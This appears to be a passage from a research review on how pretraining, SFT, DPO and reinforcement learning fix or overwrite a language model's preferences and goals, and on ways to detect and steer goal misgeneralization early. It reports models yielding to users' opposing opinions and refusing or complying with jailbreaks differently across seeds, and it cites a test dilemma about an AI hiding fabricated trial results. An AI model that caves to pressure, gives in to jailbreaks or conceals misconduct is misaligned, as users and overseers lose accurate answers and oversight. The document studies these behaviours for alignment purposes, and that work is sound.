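The average amount of yielding usually appeared before SFT began. In OLMo-3 7B it rose sharply late in pretraining, when the developers introduced text containing instructions. Before that, an opposing opinion raised the chance that the model would abandon its verdict by 24 percentage points more than a neutral remark did, and two thousand steps later the difference was 59 points. Later training raised the average in some models and lowered it in others.

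Huang and Cai also tried to use each released model's earlier checkpoints to predict which accounts it would yield on under pressure. They first allowed for verdicts that the earlier checkpoint would change even without pressure, then measured how much that checkpoint's pattern of yielding reduced the remaining prediction error. In the three models they examined most closely, pretraining checkpoints reduced it by at most 15%. On the two main post-training routes for OLMo-3 7B, the SFT checkpoint reduced it by 53% and 89%, and the DPO checkpoint by just over 90%.

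Sharing a pretrained model didn't make two released models alike either. For the 8-billion-weight version of Tülu 3, its own DPO checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining error, while a model with the same pretrained weights but different post-training removed 19%. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning were an exception. In five of these, the pretrained model removed 33% to 94%, so skipping SFT seems to preserve more of the earlier pattern.

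Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) reported a result that seems to conflict with Huang and Cai's. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, they found that refusal patterns across 150 models varied much more with the individual pretraining run than with its data, and that rerunning the same seed did not reproduce them. The two results are compatible because the comparisons differ. Chang and colleagues gave their models the same safety training, so pretraining was the main remaining difference. Huang and Cai compared models whose post-training differed, and those differences outweighed what the models had in common. The effects of pretraining can therefore last through one kind of post-training and still matter less than the choice of post-training.

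SFT can also select among behaviours a model already has from pretraining. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) asked models for random choices, such as a digit from 0 to 9, in 100 different wordings. Before SFT, the wording strongly affected which digits a model chose most often. After SFT, the wording hardly mattered, and the model's choices closely matched those it had made under one particular wording before SFT. DPO and reinforcement learning then mostly made the most common choices more likely.

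This looks like a commitment to one of several existing possibilities, though probably not one that arose by chance in a particular run. Samanta and colleagues found that a pretrained model's preferences could also predict what SFT produced in an unrelated model family. Something both families share, perhaps their data, may be responsible.

### Why some methods overwrite more than others

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested whether later training could remove a preference that earlier training had instilled. They used survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States answer differently. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they produced eleven versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ranging from one that always sided with the Republican majority to one that sided with the Democratic majority 99%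 of the time. They then trained each version further on different mixtures of the two sets of answers.

A second round of SFT could undo any of these preferences. Whatever the starting point, a mixture with 40% to 60% Democratic answers brought the model back to an even split. DPO on a balanced mixture left the models close to where they had started, and extreme versions needed a clear majority of opposing answers to reach an even split. When training included group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, some versions never returned to an even split with any mixture.

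The training formulas suggest why. Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, and a share *q* of the training examples favour A. SFT pushes the probability of A towards *q* itself, so a balanced mixture leads to 50% from any starting point. DPO measures change against a reference model, normally the model as it stood when DPO began. If *m* is the change in the log-odds of A over B since then, the average loss is

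−*q* log *σ*(*βm*) − (1 − *q*) log *σ*(−*βm*),

where *σ*(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*) and *β* sets how closely the model stays to the reference. This is lowest when

*m* = (1/*β*) log(*q*/(1 − *q*)).

With a balanced mixture, *m* is zero, so the model keeps the preference it started with. If it starts by choosing A 99% of the time, its log-odds are about 4.6. With *β* at 0.1, they reach zero when *q* is about 39%, so 61% of the examples must favour B. The calculation treats each question separately and assumes that training reaches the lowest loss, but it gives the same pattern as the experiment.

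GRPO has a different difficulty, which arises when all the answers it samples are the same. It samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that earn more reward than the others, so the model learns nothing from identical answers, which earn equal rewards. A model that chooses B 1% of the time will produce no B in about 92% of groups of eight answers. The preference persists because the model rarely tries B, much as the commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's essay expected of reinforcement learning.

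Liu and colleagues also found that models whose current preferences looked similar differed in how easily their answers could be changed, and that this difference varied with their training history. They tried five ways of changing a model's answers, some through the prompt and others through the weights. All five had less effect on models that had leaned Republican since the first stage than on models that started neutral and came to lean Republican later. The groups were broad, though, so the models that had leaned Republican throughout may simply have ended with stronger preferences.

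### Quirks and goals

Much of the apparent conflict between these findings arises because the studies measured different things. Average loss and common skills are similar across seeds, but the particular questions on which a model refuses or yields vary much more. Overall rates of refusing or yielding vary by an intermediate amount and depend strongly on the training data.

Whether an early commitment survives also depends on the stage of later training. More pretraining on ordinary text may not change an early difference if the text is unrelated to it. SFT can replace a preference outright, since it trains the model on the answer it should have given. DPO starts from the existing preference, and reinforcement learning depends on what the model already tends to do. An early commitment is therefore more likely to survive later training that includes little SFT, which fits Huang and Cai's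 exception.

The effect of model size is harder to judge. Adding capacity to small image classifiers nearly removed the effect of early data, but billion-weight language models trained on correspondingly more text still showed it. Huang and Cai found that the post-training route shaped the pattern of yielding in models of up to 70 billion weights. A model's size relative to the amount of training data may matter more than its size alone.

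None of this shows that a goal persists. Suppose two mice both learn to seek the corner, and one of them tends to hesitate at long corridors. Later training with the cheese in random places could teach both to seek the cheese without removing the hesitation. The hesitation would still distinguish the two runs, even though the goal had changed in both. Similarly, two language models can refuse different requests while following the same general policy on harmful ones.

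A direct test would start with pretrained models that had learned different training-equivalent goals because of their seeds, and none of these studies had such models. Further training only on situations where the goals call for the same behavior would not directly push the models to change, though noise or weight decay might still shift them. If the training included situations where the goals call for different behavior, the results on value preferences suggest that SFT could replace the wrong goal fairly readily. Reinforcement learning might leave the wrong goal in place if the model hardly ever did what the other goal required.

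## Detecting and steering the outcome early

To correct a wrong goal before later training entrenches it, a developer would need to know when a run settles on that goal. Spawning experiments could show this if researchers gave the finished copies tests that distinguish between the possible goals.

### A measure of commitment

Suppose we train 20 mice on mazes with the cheese in the corner, each from a different random seed, and save checkpoints at the same ten steps of every run. From each checkpoint we train ten copies to the end, each with the data in a different order. We put the trained mice in mazes where the cheese has moved, and score each mouse 1 if it seeks the cheese and 0 if it seeks the corner.

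At any given step, the scores can vary because copies of one checkpoint turn out differently, or because different checkpoints lean towards different goals. The committed share is the part of the variation that comes from the checkpoints:

committed share = 1 − (average variance among copies of one checkpoint) / (total variance)

If a fraction *p* of the mice score 1, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose half of all the mice seek the cheese, but the copies of each checkpoint split 90 to 10 one way or the other. The total variance is 0.25 and the variance among copies of the same checkpoint is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the committed share is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64.

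| Split among copies of each checkpoint | Variance among copies | Committed share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 70 to 30 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.0099 | 0.96 |

These figures are invented, and the measure is an illustration, not an established standard. Because the measure is an average, a share of 0.5 could mean that the copies of every checkpoint split about 85 to 15, or that half the runs have settled completely and the other half not at all. Researchers would need to look at the individual splits to tell which.

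Using only a few copies makes runs look more committed than they are. With two copies per checkpoint and no commitment, half the pairs would agree by chance, and the formula would give 0.5. Multiplying the variance among *n* copies by *n*/(*n* − 1) removes this bias. Even with this correction, an estimate of 0.64 from 20 runs with ten copies each would have a standard error of about 0.07.

The whole experiment needs 2,000 copies. If the checkpoints are evenly spread, the copies have half of training left on average, so training them all takes about as much compute as 1,000 full runs. That is feasible for small mazes, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents, but not for a frontier language model.

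### What early behaviour predicts

The simplest way to forecast the outcome with little compute is to test a checkpoint and assume that the finished network will behave the same way. This method would have failed for the grammar networks, which all followed the linear rule at first, and for the mice that sought the corner before they sought the cheese. It would have worked better for text classifiers, since copies of BERT near the centre of a cluster tended to stay in that cluster.

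Van der Wal and colleagues compared small language models' answers to multiple-choice science questions during training with the same models' final answers. At step 10,000 of 143,000, agreement was about 0.5, roughly the same as between finished models trained from different seeds. So 7% of the way through training, a run's answers predicted its final answers only about as well as another run's final answers did.

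Larger models can be unsteady too. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) follows OLMo3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, from an intermediate checkpoint, using a test that separates matching patterns from generalizing. As pretraining continued on randomly chosen text, the model kept switching between the two, so testing a single checkpoint would have shown only what the model was doing at that moment.

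If a mouse can already navigate, early tests of behaviour show which goal it is pursuing now, and repeated tests can show whether that goal is stable. The other signals that take little compute to measure come from the weights, so they could in principle work before the mouse can navigate. However, researchers have mostly used them to predict something other than a goal.

### Hidden Markov models of training

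Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, summarised each checkpoint with 14 measurements of its weights, such as their average size and how much they varied. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to the sequences of measurements. The model assumes that a training run is always in one of a few hidden states, that each state produces its own typical measurements, and that the next state depends only on the current one. The fitted model is a map of the routes that runs take through training.

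Across 40 seeds of a small transformer trained on modular addition, the network's path out of its first state was closely related to how long it took to solve new sums.

| Next state | Runs | Average epochs until the network solved new sums |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1,810 |
| 2 | 34 | 2,950 |
| 5 | 4 | 5,450 |

In the fastest runs, the overall size of the weights fell moderately as the network left the first state. In the others, it fell by less or by more. All these networks were learning the same task, so the route was related to when they learned it, not to which rule they learned. Hu and colleagues fitted the map to complete runs and then related each run's route to its speed, and they state that this was not forecasting.

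The random seed mattered more for some network designs than for others. All 40 runs of a standard ResNet-18 image classifier followed the same route. When the researchers removed two components that stabilise training, the runs split early into a faster group and a slower one.

Van der Wal and colleagues applied the method, with five hidden states, to their language models. Among the ten largest models, the two unstable runs left the usual path through these states long before their scores fell. The number of checkpoints each run spent in each state accounted for 99% of the variance in final accuracy among those ten runs. This is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests, because two of the ten runs were extreme and the regression had several counts with which to fit them. For the next size down, where no run was unstable, the counts accounted for 3% of the variance.

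When the researchers tried to forecast accuracy from an unfinished run, they needed at least 120,000 of its 143,000 steps. That would be too late to save much computing time, and the forecast would cover only accuracy. Hu and colleagues suggest relating the states to other outcomes, such as gender bias. The states could also be related to goals, but this would first require runs whose final goals differ.

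### Susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how one component of a network, such as an attention head, would respond if the training data shifted slightly towards a particular example. Researchers can estimate it from a single checkpoint without retraining. They add noise to the component's weights and hold the rest fixed. For each sample of noise, they record how much the network's average loss rises and how the loss on the example changes relative to that average. The susceptibility is the negative covariance of those two quantities.

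A negative value means that noise that damages the network overall also tends to make the example harder to predict, which suggests the component helps predict it. A positive value suggests the component works against that prediction.

*Embryology of a Language Model* tracks these values through 50,000 training steps in a language model with 16 attention heads. The response to repeated phrases changed slowly from around step 2,000, then quickly shortly before step 10,000, as the heads that continue such phrases formed. Different heads came to continue repeated phrases in different seeds, although the overall organisation was similar.

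Susceptibilities can show a skill developing inside a network. They haven't yet predicted which of two goals a run will end up pursuing, because all four seeds acquired the skill and there was no difference in outcome to predict. A better test would measure susceptibilities at early checkpoints of networks that later follow different rules, and check whether they predict the rule more accurately than behaviour at the same checkpoint does.

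### Luck and control

The committed share measures how much of the chance variation between ordinary runs is already fixed at a given step, not how easily someone could change the outcome on purpose. If every mouse seeks the corner, both variances are zero and the share is undefined, but moving the cheese in a tenth of the training mazes might still produce mice that seek the cheese.

So agreement between seeds is no evidence that an outcome is hard to change. In the two-feature network, a signal about 11% stronger was enough to overcome the head start from the initial weights.

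Developers could also train several seeds and keep one that passes the distinguishing tests. If a third of seeds produce the right goal, six runs give a 91% chance of finding at least one. If only one in 512 does, as with the agent that preferred a white gem to a yellow line, a 90% chance takes nearly 1,200 runs. When the right goal is that rare, it makes more sense to change the training so that it becomes common.

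### Patterning

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use susceptibilities to work out which change in the data would produce a desired change in the network. Let *h* record how heavily each training example counts, and let *μ* record some measured properties of the network. For small changes,

d*μ* = *χ* d*h*,

where *χ* is a table of susceptibilities. They then solve the equation in the other direction:

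d*h* = *χ*† d*μ*.

The symbol *χ*† stands for the pseudoinverse of *χ*, which gives the smallest change in the data when several would work.

For example, suppose that raising the weight on string A by 1 increases rule 1's complexity by 2 units without changing rule 2's, while raising the weight on string B by 1 increases rule 2's complexity by 1 unit without changing rule 1's. To make rule 1 simpler by 1 unit and rule 2 more complex by 1 unit, we would reduce the weight on A by 0.5 and raise the weight on B by 1.

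Wang and Murfet tried this on the bracket task, in which a network can learn to check nesting or merely to count brackets. Complexity here means the LLC, and making a rule more complex should make networks less likely to learn it, as it would for a Bayesian learner. The experiment had four steps:

1. Measure susceptibilities in 30 trained networks, ranging from ones that counted to ones that checked nesting.
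2. Find the training strings that affect the complexity of one rule much more than that of the other.
3. Generate more strings of those kinds and add them to the training data.
4. Train 100 new networks on each version of the data and test them on strings where the rules disagree.

One kind of string, such as "(())))", was properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. The other kind, such as "))(())", had nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but at most points in the string more had been closed than opened. Both rules reject both kinds, so the new data still did not distinguish between the rules.

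Networks trained on the original data had an average accuracy of 0.310 on the distinguishing strings. A network that consistently checks nesting scores 1, and one that consistently counts scores 0. When the researchers added the almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count, and the average fell to 0.004. Adding the almost equal strings raised it to 0.497.

The first result shows control clearly, since a change made before training removed nearly all the variation due to the seed. The second is weaker, because many networks still learned to count. Wang and Murfet had expected the almost equal strings in that experiment to make counting more complex, but the measured complexity fell for both rules, and much further for nesting. They suggest their changes to the data may have been too large for an equation that holds only for small ones.

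The networks came from ten seeds combined with ten orderings of the data. Networks that share a seed can be treated as copies of one checkpoint at step 0, so grouping the original results by seed would give the committed share before training begins.

In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet changed how much weight a small language model's training gave to words that continue a repeated phrase. Ignoring those words almost entirely prevented the attention heads that continue such phrases from forming, while giving them four times the weight made the heads form sooner. The experiment shows control over whether and when a skill develops, but it doesn't show the same control over a goal.

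In both experiments, the researchers changed the data from the start of training and did not test the same change late, so the results can't show that acting early was better. A fair comparison would add the same number of almost nested strings to the first tenth of training in some runs and to the last tenth in others, at the same learning rate. Removing the early strings afterwards would also show whether their effect lasted.

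Patterning also needs networks that already follow each rule, so that researchers can measure what makes each one more complex. Such networks are easy to get for brackets but harder to get for a goal nobody has thought of. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) extends the method to reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, to remove biases. It estimates how giving more weight to each pair of compared answers in the training data would change chosen properties of the reward model.

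Selecting data can also steer a model partway through training. In an experiment with OLMo3-32B, researchers used the original training run to find which text had encouraged pattern-matching and which had encouraged generalizing. They then continued training from an intermediate checkpoint on one kind of text or the other. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* reports that each selection stabilized the model in the intended direction, so the model was evidently not committed to either behavior at that checkpoint. The experiment was preliminary, used only one test, and did not include a matching intervention earlier in training.

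### Training on the levels with the most regret

Patterning changed which rule networks learned without adding any examples that distinguish the rules. Minimax-regret training instead looks for distinguishing levels and makes them more common. Ordinary training tries to maximise average reward over a fixed mixture of levels, whereas minimax-regret training tries to minimise the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible policy, on the mixture that makes it largest:

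min over policies *π* of max over mixtures of levels *Λ* of *G*(*π*; *Λ*),

where *G* is the regret.

Suppose the cheese has moved in 1% of mazes, rewards run from 0 to 1, and ordinary training accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best. A mouse that earns nothing in those mazes and does perfectly elsewhere falls only 0.01 short, so training can accept it. On a mixture of only those mazes, its regret, or shortfall from the best policy, is 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close enough to the minimax optimum must also do nearly as well as possible on any new mixture of the same levels.

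In practice, an algorithm called the adversary selects the training levels. The simpler version stores and replays levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also makes small edits to those levels. In the main experiments, these edits couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels distinguished the goals, and some worked with less, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. When ACCEL could calculate the best possible reward exactly, it worked in all three games with every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. That calculation is possible in a small maze but rarely in more realistic settings.

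Without it, the algorithm has to estimate the best possible reward from the highest reward the agent has earned on the level. This failed in the game with keys and chests, because the agent seldom did well by chance on levels with few chests. The estimates of regret were therefore too low, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

If no training level distinguishes the goals, replaying levels can't help. ACCEL could still prevent misgeneralization in that case, but only when the researchers allowed edits that created distinguishing levels and knew the correct reward in them. These levels explicitly break the symmetry between cheese and corner.

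The adversary operated throughout training, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not compare it with one that started late. Starting early may help when the best possible reward has to be estimated. A mouse that already runs straight to the corner may never have reached the cheese in a given maze, so the algorithm would estimate the mouse's regret there as zero and would not prioritize the maze for replay. With an exact calculation of the best possible reward, the adversary could keep finding mazes where the mouse misses the cheese, however late it started.

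### Changing the rule after training

An older method, from 2022, acts only after training has finished. Lubana and colleagues took their image classifiers that relied on an added box and tried to make them recognise the object instead. They called their method connectivity-based fine-tuning. It uses 2,500 pictures without boxes and combines three aims:

- Classify the pictures without boxes correctly.
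- Create a loss barrier, on pictures with boxes, between the new weights and the original ones.
- Make the average internal activity for each class the same with and without boxes.

The second aim moves the network away from the region where it relied on the box, and the third favours a region where it ignores the box. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when 60% of the original training pictures contained a box.

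| Method | No box | Box in a random position | Box kept, picture replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

The last column counts an answer as correct if it matches the box, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%. Ordinary fine-tuning gave good results on pictures without boxes but left the network dependent on the box when one was present. Connectivity-based fine-tuning almost eliminated that dependence. It worked less well on CIFAR-100 when 90% of the original pictures had contained a box, and the network still gave the answer indicated by the box 46% of the time after the picture had been replaced.

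This is evidence that even a finished network isn't necessarily stuck with the feature it learned to use. But the researchers had to know about the box and have pictures without it, and they didn't test the intervention early in training. The result is also about which feature a classifier uses, so it may not carry over to an agent's goal.

### The same training in a different order

Brown and Young made one of the few direct comparisons of early and late training in agents that pursue goals. They trained agents in mazes to reach one coloured shape, then trained them for equally long to reach another. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. When the two targets shared a colour or a shape, swapping the order of the stages could substantially change the agent's final preferences.

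Brown and Young explain this with a method they call latent policy gradients, which predicts an agent's preferences from its training plan alone. The method gives each colour and shape a value and scores an object by adding its two values. Training on a target object raises the values of its colour and shape until its score reaches a fixed level.

In a simplified version, that level is 4, every value starts at 0, and colour and shape are learned equally fast. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the next target is a red ring, its score is already 2 because it is red. It needs 2 more, so red and ring each gain 1.

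| Order of training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If offered a blue cross and a blue ring, the first agent would choose the cross 73% of the time and the second agent 27%. Each agent learns the value of red early, which leaves it less to learn about the second shape, much as feature *x* removed the error signal for *y* in the two-feature network. In this simplified version, the order of the two targets would make no difference if they shared no features.

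The full method allows some features to be learned faster than others and lets training on one feature affect the value of another. When fitted only to agents trained on a single target, it predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. It can therefore forecast something close to a goal before training starts. But it predicts from the choice of training targets and cannot represent differences between seeds.

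The order of the stages accounted for only a small part of the variation between agents, less than the simplified example suggests. A version of the method that ignored order predicted preferences almost as well. Each agent had only one seed, so chance may also explain some of the differences between particular pairs.

### Teaching values from the start of pretraining

The idea of acting early is most developed for language models. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) argue that developers add values too late, after a model has learned most of its skills from text by many writers. They propose rewriting the training text as the experiences of a single first-person character, including conversations with teachers and family, and ordering it from simple to complex. They expect a model trained this way to commit early to the values in the text, so that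 its skills and values become hard to separate.

The paper by Aydin and colleagues is a proposal with no experiments. They acknowledge that the developer would have to choose the values at the start, and that the resulting model might be harder to adapt to other purposes.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wrote a constitution, a statement of the principles a model should follow, and had another language model comment on about 10% of the pretraining documents in light of those principles. The comments were short first-person reflections inserted partway through the documents, and they made up only about 0.55% of all the training text. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless.

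The main experiment used 3-billion-weight models and 500 billion tokens of training text. Some models saw the reflections throughout pretraining, and others only in midtraining, the closing stage of pretraining. Both groups learned from the same reflections and documents. All the models then received the same supervised fine-tuning, with answers written in the voice of the intended character.

Moral dilemmas with two options tested whether the values carried over to new situations. In one, an AI finds fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can still get the drug. Models that had seen the reflections throughout chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining group. In a smaller experiment, using models with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, the difference was only about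 4 points. On the harder questions about the constitution itself, the advantage grew from about 7 points to 14.

Acting early didn't help with everything. Adding the reflections only in midtraining worked at least as well against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer harmful requests. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to the reflections strengthens the refusals the model later learns in fine-tuning. This explanation fits Lu and colleagues' results with safety text.

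The advantage on the dilemmas also depended on the final fine-tuning, appearing only when the example answers matched the character from pretraining. With the original answers to the same prompts, the model's choices did not reflect the values from pretraining. Raising the share of safety examples in fine-tuning from 0% to 60% made little difference to results on the dilemmas, but it reduced successful jailbreaks.

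The researchers then trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All of them did worse on the dilemmas and the constitution afterward, but those that had seen reflections from the start still did better than the others. Resistance to jailbreaks fell sharply in every model. On one set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples largely prevented both declines.

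Minder and colleagues conclude that post-training can't install values that a model did not learn in pretraining. That goes further than their evidence, which comes mainly from one kind of fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues found that a second round of fine-tuning on example answers could reverse any of the political preferences they tested. Preferences on survey questions may be easier to change than the values a model applies to moral dilemmas, but neither paper tests both.

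This is still the closest thing to a test of the same intervention made early and late in a language model, and the early intervention did better on some measures. But the early group was trained on reflections throughout pretraining, not just at the beginning. Its advantage could come from the number of different contexts in which they appeared, or from the larger training steps that are usual before the final stage, a complication Pawlak also found in the blurring experiments.

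The results also come from one seed per configuration, and the researchers inferred each model's choice from the probabilities it gave the two options, without observing it act. Testing whether the start of pretraining matters in particular would require one group of models that saw the reflections only in, say, the first tenth, and another that saw the same number in a later tenth with equally large steps. Using several seeds in each group would show how much of the difference was due to timing and how much to chance.
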